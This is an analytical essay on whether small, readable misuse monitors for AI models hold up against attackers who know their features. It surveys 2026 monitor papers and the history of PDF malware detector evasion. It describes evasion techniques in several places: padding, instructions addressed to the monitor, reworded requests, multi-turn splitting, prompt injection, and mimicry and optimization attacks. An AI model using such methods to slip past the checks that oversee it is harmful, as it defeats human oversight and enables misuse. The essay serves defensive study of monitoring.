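# Can small, interpretable misuse monitors withstand attackers who know their features?

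## What a misuse monitor is and what an attacker can know about it

A misuse monitor reads conversations with an AI model and flags those in which someone appears to be seeking harmful help, such as working attack code or instructions for a weapon. It is separate from the model's own refusals. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, judge current training methods too fragile to rely on, and the large AI companies now run a second check alongside the model. Some of these monitors are themselves large language models. Others are small and readable. They measure a short list of properties of the conversation, known as features, and combine them using a rule a person can follow. Reviewers can then see why the monitor flagged a given user, and so can an attacker who gets the list. Computer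 security researchers have debated for two decades whether a detector can keep working after attackers learn its features. They have mostly studied malicious files and network intrusions, but most of their vocabulary also applies to conversations.

### The parts of a monitor

A monitor may read only the user's messages, or the model's replies as well, or, if the model is an agent that can send emails and run programs, the actions it takes. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) describe a monitor by the part of the record it sees, the points at which it looks, and the function that turns what it sees into a score. They ran 17 configurations on about 6,200 transcripts. In some transcripts, the user gave the harmful instruction in innocent-looking pieces. In others, the instruction was in an email or web page that the agent read, which is called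 prompt injection. Monitors that judged the agent's actions separated harmful from harmless injection transcripts almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99, while those that judged the content of the conversation had an AUC of 0.52. AUC is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. Some of the monitors were off-the-shelf guard models whose list of harms doesn't include injection, which probably explains part of the gap.

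A monitor also has to flag misuse in time to stop it. In one transcript, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and emails out the stolen data at message 68. A flag at message 71 is correct but too late to stop the data from being sent.

Some monitors, called probes, are small classifiers that take a language model's activations as input instead of text. Activations are the long lists of internal numbers the model computes as it processes a conversation. Since the model computes them anyway, running a probe adds almost no computation.

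From whatever it reads, the monitor extracts features x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Each might be a count, a yes/no fact or the presence of some concept. The simplest readable way to combine them is a weighted sum,

s(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b,

with a flag whenever s(x) reaches a threshold τ. Take an invented monitor with three features: whether the user asks for working attack code (weight 2), whether the conversation names a specific target (weight 1.5), and how many earlier requests the model refused (weight 0.5 each). Let b be −3 and τ be 0. A conversation with the first two features and one earlier refusal scores 2 + 1.5 + 0.5 − 3 = 1, and the monitor flags it. A reviewer can work out that the flag would have stood without the refusal (0.5) but not without the named target (−0.5). An attacker with the same numbers can do the same subtraction. A plain checklist is a special case: give every rule a weight of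 1, set b to 0, and flag at 1.

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) chooses τ in a common way, setting each monitor's threshold so that it flags 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real users and then keeping it fixed.

When a monitor flags a conversation, the system may block the reply, pass the conversation on for slower but better review, or start an investigation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) proposes the second approach, in which a probe that takes little compute checks everything and sends uncertain cases to a larger model or to human reviewers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a team that investigates suspicious activity on its Claude models, identifies who is behind it where it can, and bans the accounts. For a study of cyber misuse, Anthropic used 832 accounts that it had banned between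 March 2025 and March 2026. It had found them through automated safeguards and human investigation.

Small, interpretable and public are different properties, though they are often confused. The simplest probe is very small, since it just averages the weighted sum above over the words of the conversation. Kramár and colleagues estimate that even their best probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model monitor. But nobody can read the simplest probe, because its xᵢ are unnamed internal quantities of the model. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, two of the text monitors that Karne tested, are public, since anyone can download them, but each has about 8 billion parameters and neither is readable. A company could also use a readable list of twelve rules as its monitor and keep the list secret. Readability does not itself cause a leak, but it makes one more damaging, because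 an attacker can use the leaked monitor immediately.

### Why low false-positive rates matter most

Misuse is rare, and rarity does strange things to the arithmetic. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, and that a monitor catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It produces 80 true flags and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. In general, if p is the share of conversations that are harmful, r the catch rate and f the false-positive rate, the chance that a flagged conversation is really harmful is

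pr / (pr + (1 − p)f),

and when p is tiny the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless f is tiny as well.

| Catch rate | False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 80 | 99,990 | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 80 | about 1,000 | 7% |
| 80% | 0.01% | 80 | about 100 | 44% |

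Making the monitor catch everything barely helps. Cutting false positives by a factor of a hundred changes the job from hopeless to manageable.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this point using the example of a small computer installation with a million log entries and two real intrusions a day, each touching ten entries. Even a detector that caught every intrusion could flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless entries if two-thirds of its alarms were to be genuine. The paper also cites studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, which suggested that people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

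The harm from false alarms depends on what a flag triggers. If it blocks the user, 9,999 people with harmless requests get an unexplained refusal. If it only sends the conversation to a second, better check, the monitor has reduced a million conversations to about ten thousand, which may be what its owner wanted.

Either way, a monitor's average performance is a poor guide. Karne had 647 harmful requests reworded to imply their aim without stating it. The guard model WildGuard had an AUC of 0.96 on these requests, but flagged only 54% of them at a 1% false-positive rate. Pramod and colleagues reject the F1 score, which combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are right. It depends on how common misuse is in the test set, and misuse is far more common in test sets than in real traffic. They instead report AUC and the catch rate at a fixed false-positive rate of 10%, the top row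 of the table.

To evade the monitor, an attacker only has to bring a harmful conversation's score below τ, not make the conversation look innocent. Raising τ to avoid flagging harmless users therefore also reduces how far the attacker has to lower the score.

### What an attacker can know

*Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, a 2014 study by Šrndić and Laskov of the online PDF malware detector PDFrate, divides an attacker's knowledge into three parts: the features, the training data, and the classification algorithm with its parameters. Rating knowledge of each as high or low gives eight scenarios. Šrndić and Laskov studied only the four in which the attacker knows the features well. An attacker without that knowledge would have to infer the features from the detector's outputs or measure how it responds to changes in the raw file, and they knew of no technique for doing either.

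An attacker who knows the features knows what to imitate. With the training data as well, the attacker can build a stand-in for the detector and practice against it in private, so that the defender sees only the finished attempt. With the parameters, the attacker can copy the detector itself. For a weighted sum, the parameters are the weights and b. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, treats an attacker who has them as an unlikely worst case, worth testing because it puts an upper bound on the damage. But if a readable monitor has been published or leaked in full, attackers should ordinarily be expected to have its parameters.

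Attackers also differ in how much of a monitor's output they can see. PDFrate gave every visitor a percentage, which, as Šrndić and Laskov pointed out, reveals much more than a yes or no. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, likewise distinguishes attackers who receive only labels from those who also receive the system's confidence. Seeing the output can partly make up for not knowing the design. By 2017 other researchers were reporting attacks that needed only the output, although *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field, objected that even those attackers usually know something about the features. A conversation monitor that blocks replies shows the attacker a yes or no each time, while one that quietly refers conversations to reviewers may give no sign until the account is closed. An attacker facing the second kind could know every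 feature and still not know whether an attempt had worked.

An attacker who knows which numbers to change may still be unable to change them. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) separates the problem space Z, which holds the real objects (files, programs, conversations), from the feature space X, which holds the lists of numbers a detector computes from them through a mapping φ: Z → X. The attacker needs a real object z′ that still does its harm and for which s(φ(z′)) falls below τ, but φ generally has no inverse, because many objects can share one list of numbers and some lists belong to no object. Šrndić and Laskov encountered such a list when an algorithm working only on features gave a PDF a file size of −426,760. Changing one feature can also change others. A longer author name, for example, makes the file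 larger, which shifts the relative position of everything else in it.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on a real attack: the attacker must have the means to make the change, the harmful function must survive it, the result should look plausible to a person, and simple clean-up of the input should not undo it. Attackers can meet these constraints, and their automated attack on Android malware detectors took minutes per app on average. In conversations, some of the constraints look easier to meet, since almost any wording is valid input, while a PDF with a misplaced byte may not open. Checking that the function survives looks harder, because someone who alters malware can run it to find out, while someone who rewords a request has to judge whether the answer is still the help they wanted.

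Cryptographers have a standard rule for how much of this a defender should assume the attacker knows. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs required that a military cipher system cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the modern form: security must rest only on the choice of keys, and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. Claude Shannon's version was "the enemy knows the system". Designers may still keep a design secret, but they should plan as though it were public.

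*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies the principle to machine learning. It allows a defender to keep a small secret, provided that the secret is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Little in a readable monitor meets both conditions. Features take work to choose and check, so a defender can't quickly replace a leaked list. Weights and thresholds are easier to change, but a monitor with twelve features has only thirteen numbers in its formula, and an attacker who sees exact scores can soon work them out. Machine learning also lacks the guarantees that make the principle comfortable in cryptography. NIST notes that no information-theoretic security proofs exist for the widely used algorithms, so a defender who discloses the design has only test results to rely on. Secrecy may still help. *A Marauder's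 Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) grants that a closed design makes attacks harder, but holds that an adaptive attacker can get around it.

### What it would mean to survive

The strictest standard is that no evasion exists. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because a defender has to show that no attack works, while experiments can only show that the attacks somebody tried did not. The usual measure, evasion robustness, is the share of harmful test items for which a given attack fails to produce an undetected version. The score depends on the attack, so a monitor that scores 100% against last year's attack could score zero against the next one. Few published defences of any kind have held up under serious attack, so anyone who applies this standard to small monitors should apply it to large ones too.

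A monitor meets a looser standard if evading it is a substantial burden for attackers, who might need more time or skill, lose accounts, or get a worse answer from the model. Detection has mostly worked this way in practice, but the burden can change over time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that persistent actors continuously test the company's safeguards and try to get around them, and that one espionage group had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. Security products on a victim's computer are not conversation monitors, but retries that take little effort would make either easier to evade.

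A monitor can also be judged only on whether it is useful within a larger system, even if it can't stop a determined attacker. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, but Google DeepMind still used their findings when it put probes into Gemini. A probe that screens all traffic with very little compute can catch people who make no effort to hide, and leave the more compute-intensive checks for the doubtful cases. Even this modest standard requires the monitor to catch something that the rest of the system would have let through. Karne's seven monitors did worst in this respect. At a 1% false-positive rate, each caught requests the model would have refused anyway 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as requests the model would have answered.

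## The case for small monitors that people can read

In 2026 several research groups published small monitors that people can at least partly read. Such a monitor needs so little compute that a company can run it on every message. Reviewers can check the reasons for a flag, and users can dispute them. Specialists can audit the rules, share them and change them without retraining a model, and when the monitor makes a mistake, people can find out why. The groups' case for these monitors doesn't depend on attackers staying ignorant of the features, because a company gets these benefits whether or not anyone is attacking it. If attackers do learn the features, the company can edit the rules.

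Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, argue from experience in computer security, where defenders have long shared detection rules for tools such as Snort, which watches network traffic, and YARA, which matches patterns in malicious files. Attackers can read shared rules too, yet rule-based detection "remains central in modern cybersecurity". Once one defender writes a rule for a new scam, others can use it. Most detectors that read a model's activations learn instead from large sets of examples with labels like "cybercrime" or "hate speech". They pick up whatever the examples have in common, so a detector trained on racist text may flag harmless questions about ethnic cultures, and developers can't fix that by editing a rule.

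Misuse is rare, so most flags are wrong and someone may have to clear them, which is easier when the monitor gives reasons. A reviewer who learns that the user asked for attack code and named a target can check those two facts, while one who gets only a score of 0.93 has to read the conversation and guess. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) adds that auditors may need to check a blocked prompt against company policy or the law, and that what counts as acceptable varies by culture, region and organization.

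Small monitors also add little delay. *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security* (Yu and Guo, 2026) proposes checking every sensitive action before an agent takes it, such as sending an email or running a command. Its detector took 4.6 milliseconds per check on one CPU thread. Alternatives built on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, took about 43 milliseconds on a GPU, even though they used the model only to turn text into a list of numbers. A language model that writes out a verdict would take longer. The monitor that Rozenfeld and colleagues built adds 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 their main test model takes per token (a word or part of one). For a 500-token answer, that adds about a tenth of a second to the model's 16 seconds.

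### Rules over named concepts

GAVEL looks for 23 named concepts in a model's activations. Some are things the model tells a person to do, such as clicking a link or sending money. Others are ways the model behaves, such as making threats or posing as a human, and the rest are tasks and topics. Nine rules combine the concepts. The rule for tax scams is

threaten AND taxation,

and the rule for phishing is

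create content AND (tell someone to click OR tell someone to provide something OR personal information).

Rozenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 300 short texts expressing each of 23 concepts. The monitored model then revises each text while instructed to think about the concept, and the system records its activations. A small neural network learns from these recordings to recognize all 23 concepts. The trained network scores a conversation five tokens at a time. Once a concept's score passes its threshold, the concept counts as present for the rest of the conversation. The monitor flags the conversation as soon as the concepts present satisfy a rule, and the reviewer sees which rule fired and which words triggered each concept.

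The best evidence for naming the concepts is a comparison of GAVEL with a classifier that read the same kind of activations but learned whole categories of misuse. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested both on nine kinds of misuse and, for each kind, 500 harmless conversations on related topics. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of misuse caught and the share of harmless conversations not flagged. GAVEL scored 96% and the classifier 92%. The gap in false positives was widest for phishing, where the classifier flagged 35% of the harmless conversations and GAVEL flagged almost none.

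GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test conversations, which may have made the test easier. GAVEL's false-positive rate was 0.8% on ordinary dialogues from one public collection and 8.8% on those from another. At the higher rate, GAVEL would raise far too many false flags for people to review.

The rules are easy to audit. The one for election propaganda is "create content AND electoral politics". Anyone who reads it can see that it also covers a school essay about voting, and a company can decide whether it wants that. With an ordinary classifier, the company might not find out until students complained.

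Two of the advertised benefits have limits. A company can write a new rule without retraining only if the rule uses concepts that the network already detects. Adding a concept requires training the network on new texts. And people can read the rules but not the network that detects the concepts. If the network marks a polite reminder as a threat, a reviewer can see the mistake in the highlighted words but not its cause.

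### Rules over the order of turns

*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses no neural network and reads only the text. It is designed for attackers who spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. For each turn, meaning a user message and the reply to it, the monitor checks whether each of 15 facts is true. Six concern the user's message (such as whether it states a harmful aim), seven concern the reply (such as whether it contains step-by-step detail), and two concern the earlier conversation. Ten rules then specify forbidden patterns, four within one turn and six across two consecutive turns.

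The rules use temporal logic, which adds to AND, OR and NOT some operators for time. F means "at some turn" and X means "at the next turn". One rule is

F(harmful aim ∧ X(request to continue ∧ Q)),

where Q holds if the reply has real content, includes at least one kind of usable detail, and is not an effective refusal. Suppose the user states a harmful aim at turn 4. The monitor moves from its starting state to a waiting state. If the user asks to continue at turn 5 and the reply satisfies Q, it moves to an alarm state and stays there. Otherwise it returns to the start, unless turn 5 also states a harmful aim, in which case it keeps waiting. Every rule requires some help in the reply, so a user can't set off the alarm just by asking.

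Each alarm comes with what Li and colleagues call a witness, which lists the rule, the turns that matched it, the facts that held at those turns, and the text behind each fact. A reviewer can go straight to the matching turns in a long conversation, and a program can rerun the decision. In a check on 5,000 randomly generated sequences of facts, rerunning the decision from the witness reproduced the alarm in all 1,652 cases.

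This check shows only that the alarms follow from the facts. The facts may still be wrong about a conversation, because they depend on 52 text matchers that look for words and patterns in English and Chinese. Li and colleagues warn that facts based on scattered surface cues become unreliable when someone paraphrases. They therefore require several pieces of evidence together, but that evidence still comes from matching text. The matching layer is also harder to read than the rules, and some of its signals have names like "u_p4k_direct".

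On 10,075 test dialogues from three benchmarks, SpecGuard caught 91% to 98% of the harmful ones, with false-positive rates of 2.8%, 3.6% and 10.7%. It took 13.8 milliseconds per turn on an ordinary processor. Its F1 scores were 0.94 to 0.98, while the best of four guard models with 2 to 8 billion parameters scored 0.65 to 0.76.

That gap overstates the advantage. The guard models had to judge each turn alone, and Li and colleagues left the models' thresholds at the defaults. On the English version of one benchmark, the guard model ShieldGemma had an F1 of only 0.17 because its threshold was too high for that test. It ranked the dialogues nearly as well as SpecGuard did, with an AUC of 0.90 against 0.94. More than half of the dialogues in each benchmark were also harmful, which inflates F1 scores. Still, ten rules and some text patterns did at least as well as models with billions of parameters,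 so making the monitor readable does not seem to have reduced its accuracy much here.

### Marked words and behavioral features

Islam and Surdeanu's monitor, LEG, reads only the user's prompt. A neural network turns each word, in its context, into a list of numbers, and two small classifiers use these numbers. One labels the whole prompt safe or unsafe, and the other labels each word. Given a request for help breaking into an account, LEG marks the prompt "unsafe" and picks out "hack", "steal" and "personal data".

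Existing datasets had no labels for individual words, so Islam and Surdeanu got them from GPT-4o-mini. Language models tend to accept a question's premise, so the researchers asked about each prompt twice, once assuming it was safe and once assuming it was unsafe. They kept the word labels only if GPT-4o-mini accepted the true premise and rejected the false one.

The largest version of LEG has 304 million parameters, and it roughly matched guard models more than twenty times its size. On one dataset its F1 was 87.5%, compared with 86.8% for a model with 8 billion parameters. On another it was 87.7%, compared with 88.9% for a model with 7 billion. On datasets unlike the one it had trained on, LEG scored between 62% and 82%.

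An explanation can look sensible but have nothing to do with the decision. To test this, Islam and Surdeanu hid the words that LEG had marked most confidently and ran it again. For the version trained on the first dataset, F1 fell from 88% to 66% with one word hidden and to 38% with three, so its verdicts depended on those words. For the version trained on the second dataset, hiding three words only reduced F1 from 88% to 78%, so the marked words explained much less of its decisions.

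LEG marks words to explain its verdicts, which helps reviewers and could also help attackers. But nobody can follow how the network gets from those words to a verdict, so LEG is better described as explainable than as readable. It also has no rules to edit, so a company that changes its policy has to retrain it.

Yu and Guo took their approach from payment fraud, where detectors look for patterns across many transactions. Their detector computes 42 features of an agent's session in five groups: the prompt (its length, suspicious keywords), the session so far (retries, refused actions), the tool the agent is about to use, the context (whether it includes untrusted content), and the trajectory, or how risk has developed over several turns. One trajectory feature is the share of the last three turns that used a high-risk tool. The detector sums the outputs of 180 small decision trees into a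 risk score, then allows, restricts or blocks the action.

In a test on 12,000 simulated sessions, the detector scored each session after every turn. Its precision (the share of flags that were right) was 0.90, its recall (the catch rate) was 0.66, and its F1 was 0.76, compared with 0.71 for the best Qwen-based alternative. Despite the low recall, the detector stopped 92% of attacks, because one early flag is enough to stop an attack. False positives are a bigger problem. If about half of the scored items came from attacks, these figures imply a false-positive rate of around 7%, and at that rate nearly every flag would be wrong where attacks are rare.

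Because the features have names and fall into groups, Yu and Guo could remove a group and see what changed. The full detector had an F1 of 0.81. The trajectory features alone reached 0.76, and dropping the context features raised F1 slightly, to 0.82. Readers can also see from the feature list one reason the trajectory features did so well. One of the four simulated attack types was a rapid series of sensitive actions, and one of the features measures exactly that. The test therefore shows that the detector finds patterns it was designed to find, but real attacks may look different.

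An analyst can say what each feature measures but could not work out a score by hand, as they could with the weighted sum of three features described earlier. Each of the 180 trees can apply up to four tests in a row, which allows nearly 3,000 endpoints across all the trees.

### A fault that readable features exposed

The most instructive case is a monitor that turned out to be much worse than it first looked. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, wanted to predict from the shape of a conversation whether an attack on a model would succeed. They turned each message into a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, so that a conversation became a path v₁, v₂, …, v_N. Their features describe the path. One is its total length,

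L = ‖v₂ − v₁‖ + ‖v₃ − v₂‖ + … + ‖v_N − v_{N−1}‖,

and others include the distance from start to finish and how directly the path gets there.

To generate the data, a language model attacked four target models, including a copy of itself, by steering each conversation step by step toward a forbidden request. About 70% of the 7,525 attacks succeeded. Simple classifiers distinguished the successful attacks from the failed ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.991.

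Ozmen and Majumdar then measured each feature's contribution and found that the number of turns dominated the rest. The experiment stopped a successful attack as soon as it succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, but let a failed one run to the limit of eight, so the classifiers had mostly learned that long conversations were failures. This would be useless in a live monitor, because at turn three there is no way to tell whether the conversation is about to end.

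Removing the number of turns from the features left the AUC at 0.991 and made path length (L) the most important feature. The formula for L adds a term for every message, so L is largely a count of the turns. If the features had been unnamed, the same analysis would have shown which input mattered but not why, and the researchers could easily have mistaken the result for a discovery about how attacks unfold.

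To remove the effect properly, Ozmen and Majumdar kept only conversations with at least six turns and cut them all to the first six. This left 2,926 conversations, and the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. They also estimated how much of the original result came from length. If scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, then

AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where d is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.991 gives d = 3.35, and an AUC of 0.70 gives d = 0.74. If length and shape contribute independently, their squares add up, so length accounts for 3.35² − 0.74² out of 3.35², or about 95%. This is a rough figure, since the two AUCs come from different sets of conversations and the assumptions are convenient ones. But the drop in AUC is large enough to make the point without it.

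The classifier still had an AUC of 0.61 using only the first two turns. Llama Guard 4, a model that detects harmful content, was at chance even with four turns. That comparison is a little unfair, because Llama Guard is designed to detect harm that has already appeared, not to predict whether an attack will work. A more serious limitation is that every conversation in the data was an attack, so the results don't show how often the monitor would flag ordinary users.

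Ozmen and Majumdar recommend that anyone comparing conversations of different lengths report results both with and without equalizing the lengths. Readable features were useful here before any attacker was involved. The original monitor, if deployed, would have failed as soon as conversations ended for reasons other than those in the experiment.

### Which attackers the designs have faced

Only GAVEL's evaluation included deliberate attempts to evade the monitor, and nothing in its description suggests those attackers knew the list of concepts. Rozenfeld and colleagues tried three general attacks on GAVEL and on GPT-4, which they had told what to look for. The first padded the harmful content with harmless chatter, the second addressed instructions to the monitor, and the third had the model make the conversation less noticeable. The table shows the percentage of harmful conversations each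 monitor caught for five of the nine kinds of misuse.

| Misuse | No attack (GAVEL / GPT-4) | Padding | Instructions to the monitor | Less noticeable wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 95 / 98 | 97 / 55 | 96 / 55 | 96 / 91 |
| Encouraging delusions | 90 / 90 | 87 / 12 | 87 / 49 | 97 / 56 |
| Election propaganda | 99 / 85 | 99 / 15 | 99 / 63 | 100 / 85 |
| Tax scam | 86 / 96 | 86 / 0 | 86 / 28 | 71 / 91 |
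| Online shopping scam | 90 / 87 | 89 / 1 | 90 / 12 | 100 / 97 |

GAVEL's design probably explains the first two results. Once the network has detected a concept, that concept stays present, so padding can't dilute it. The network also doesn't follow instructions, so an attacker has none to override. Other small monitors that don't follow instructions should share this second advantage. But GPT-4 dates from 2023 and today's models are far stronger, so the table is weak evidence about current language-model monitors.

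The third attack is the closest to what an informed attacker would do, and it had mixed results. GAVEL did well on most kinds of misuse but caught only 71% of tax scams, while GPT-4 caught 91%. Rozenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could try to cause harm without setting off the concepts. They expect this to be difficult, since a tax scam works less well without a threat, but they leave testing it to future work. The tax result is a reason for caution, because a general effort to avoid notice was enough to lower GAVEL's catch rate on those scams by 15 percentage points.

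None of the other four papers describes a test against an attacker who knew the monitor's features. Li and colleagues assume an adversary who chooses each message based on the conversation so far, but they evaluate SpecGuard on fixed benchmark dialogues, in which no attacker was reacting to it. They concede that publishing the rules could help attackers, but argue that readable rules "chiefly benefit defenders and can be revised as attacks evolve".

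Islam and Surdeanu test LEG on unfamiliar datasets, new categories of risk, and harmless prompts that contain alarming words. These tests are useful, but none involves an attacker who has seen the marked words. Yu and Guo use artificial attacks that follow templates, and they name adaptation to changing attacks as future work. In the PsychoPass experiments, the attacking model adapted to its target's refusals but not to the monitor, and it used only one strategy.

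The case for these monitors therefore depends heavily on the reply that defenders can revise the rules. GAVEL offers some support for that reply. Rozenfeld and colleagues built a tool that drafts the concepts, rules and training texts from a written description of a kind of misuse. Without manual tuning, its output caught 76% of phishing examples from an existing benchmark and 91% to 98% of examples in three other categories. A defender with such a tool could probably respond quickly to a new attack. But none of the five papers reports a case in which an attacker evaded the monitor, the defender revised it, and the attacker tried again.

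## The case against known features: PDF malware detectors

In 2012, two researchers built a detector for malicious PDF files and published most of its features. Other researchers evaded it, the designers added a new defense, and a third group automated the evasion. These experiments are the best-documented support for the pessimistic view that the features a detector can easily measure mostly just correlate with harm, so attackers who learn which features count can change them and still do the harm.

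A malicious PDF typically exploits a flaw in the program that opens it to run the attacker's code on the victim's computer. An attacker who changes the file to evade a detector has to keep that code working.

### PDFrate and its 202 features

Smutz and Stavrou (2012) introduced the detector PDFrate in *Malicious PDF Detection using Metadata and Structural Features*. It computes 202 hand-designed features. Some describe a file's metadata, such as the length of the title or the author's name. Others describe its structure, such as the number of fonts, the size of the images, and the number of JavaScript markers. Smutz and Stavrou described 135 of the features in a technical report with the same title and left the other 67 undisclosed.

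PDFrate gets its features by searching the file's raw bytes for patterns. It doesn't interpret the file as a PDF reader would or examine what any embedded code does. Smutz and Stavrou had good reason to design it this way, because malicious files are often malformed, which defeats tools that attempt deeper analysis. PJScan, an earlier detector that extracts and examines JavaScript, could analyze only 17% of the malicious files they had collected from a university network.

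PDFrate combines the features with a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to the features and votes "malicious" or "harmless", and PDFrate's score is the percentage of trees that vote "malicious". The trees differ because each learns from a random sample of the training files and chooses each test from a random selection of 43 features. People can understand what most of the features measure, but nobody can follow 1,000 trees, so PDFrate is only partly readable, like the agent monitor built by Yu and Guo.

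Smutz and Stavrou trained PDFrate on 10,000 files, half of them malicious, from the public Contagio collection. They tested it on 100,000 files from the university network. With a threshold of 50%, it caught all 297 malicious files and wrongly flagged 243 of the 99,703 harmless ones, or 0.24%. More than half of the files it flagged were malicious, although only about 3 in 1,000 of the files tested were.

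PDF malware detectors don't need many features to be accurate. PDFrate's error rate fell quickly as Smutz and Stavrou added the first 20 or so features, then more slowly. Liu and Nicholas (2023) reported an accuracy of up to 99.75% with a small feature set that requires little knowledge of the PDF format. But high accuracy on ordinary malware doesn't show how well a detector will work once attackers alter files to evade it.

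### What attackers gained by knowing the features

Šrndić and Laskov tested this on the live PDFrate website in their 2014 study. They used 100 malicious files that PDFrate had been trained on, which should have made the files especially hard to disguise. All but three had a score of 100%. They wrote their own code to compute the 135 published features and built a tool that could change 68 of them, 35 in either direction and 33 only upward. After altering the files, they used a separate malware analysis service to confirm that the exploits were intact.

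Šrndić and Laskov simulated four attackers who knew the published features. One knew nothing else, and the other three also knew the algorithm, the training data or both. The researchers replaced unknown training data with files they collected themselves, and an unknown algorithm with a different type of classifier. They did all the preparation offline and sent PDFrate only the finished files.

They also tried two methods. Mimicry made each malicious file's features resemble those of a harmless file, while optimization used an algorithm to lower the score given by a stand-in detector. An attacker who knew only the features could reduce the median score from 100% to 42% with mimicry and to about 34% with optimization. An attacker who knew everything could reduce it to 28% with mimicry, so the features-only attacker achieved about 66 points of the 72-point drop. That attacker did so without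 knowing a third of the features or being able to directly change another third. Šrndić and Laskov concluded that knowing just part of the feature set may help attackers more than people had thought.

Training data was the next most useful thing for the attacker to know, mainly because it made the scores from the attacker's private copy of PDFrate closer to the real ones. Without it, the altered files had a median score of 18% on the copy and 37% on the real PDFrate. With it, the medians were 29% and 28%, even though the copy lacked a third of the features.

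Medians don't show how many files would get past a given threshold. When Smutz and Stavrou repeated the attacks for *When a Tree Falls* (2016), they reported the scores in bands. The table shows how many of the 100 malicious files fell below two possible thresholds.

| What the attacker knew | Method | Scored below 50% | Scored 25% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Mimicry | 72 | 2 |
| Features and algorithm | Mimicry | 85 | 7 |
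| Features and training data | Mimicry | 74 | 10 |
| Features, algorithm and training data | Mimicry | 95 | 33 |
| Features | Optimization | 99 | 7 |
| Features and training data | Optimization | 99 | 4 |

With a threshold of 50%, the finding holds. An attacker who knows only the features gets most of the files through, so knowing more helps little. With a threshold of 25%, the same attacker gets almost none through, while one who knows everything gets a third through. However, in another test from the 2016 paper, on 100,000 files from web and email traffic, the lower threshold would have raised the false-positive rate from 0.24% to about 1.7%.

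An attacker who has a readable monitor's exact rules and weights is close to the fourth row, even without the training data.

Šrndić and Laskov saw no way to protect hand-picked features other than hiding a "critical mass" of them. Hiding a third of PDFrate's features hadn't helped, but those features were a poor choice. Smutz and Stavrou (2015), in *Discerning Machine Learning Degradation via Ensemble Classifier Mutual Agreement Analysis*, checked PDFrate's source code and found that most of the hidden features measured rare structural items. None of the hidden features was among the 20 most important, and only 14 were in the top 100. The 2014 attack therefore shows that hiding unimportant features doesn't help, but it is weak evidence about hiding important ones.

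A stronger objection to drawing general lessons from this attack is that it depended on a difference between how PDFrate and ordinary PDF readers interpret a file. As Maiorca and Biggio (2017) explain in *Digital Investigation of PDF Files*, Adobe Reader ignores some content that PDFrate counted. Šrndić and Laskov acknowledged that their changes were trivial to detect for anyone who knew what to look for. If the attack worked only because of this flaw, a defender could fix it and keep the features.

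### Training on the attacks a defender expects

Smutz and Stavrou anticipated mimicry when they designed PDFrate. In their 2012 paper, they replaced malicious examples' values for the six most important features with random values typical of harmless files. PDFrate's error rate rose from 0.14% to about 22%.

Their solution was to alter some of the malicious training examples in the same way and retrain the detector, a method Šrndić and Laskov call vaccination. It seemed to work well. Altering 1% of the training data reduced the error rate on the disguised examples from 26% to 1.1%, and raised it on ordinary files only from 0.14% to 0.16%. Smutz and Stavrou concluded that PDFrate could resist mimicry even by attackers who knew its features, algorithm and training data.

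But Smutz and Stavrou had vaccinated PDFrate against an attack that altered only the numbers it computes from files, not the files themselves. When Šrndić and Laskov tried to produce real files with the required values, the attack mostly failed. They could change only five of the ten most important features, and each change disturbed other features.

Šrndić and Laskov then tried their own mimicry attack on a copy of PDFrate vaccinated against the original attack. The copy's accuracy on the attack files fell below 10%. When they vaccinated it against their own attack instead, it resisted. They concluded that vaccination works against any attack the defender correctly anticipates, but that it is unrealistic to expect defenders to anticipate attacks correctly.

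This result bears on the argument that defenders can revise a readable monitor's rules. PDFrate's defenders could revise it with little effort and almost no loss of accuracy, but each revision protected only against the attack it was designed for. A defender who waits for real attacks also has to learn of them before revising anything, and a successful evasion doesn't trigger a flag.

### Evading detectors using only their scores

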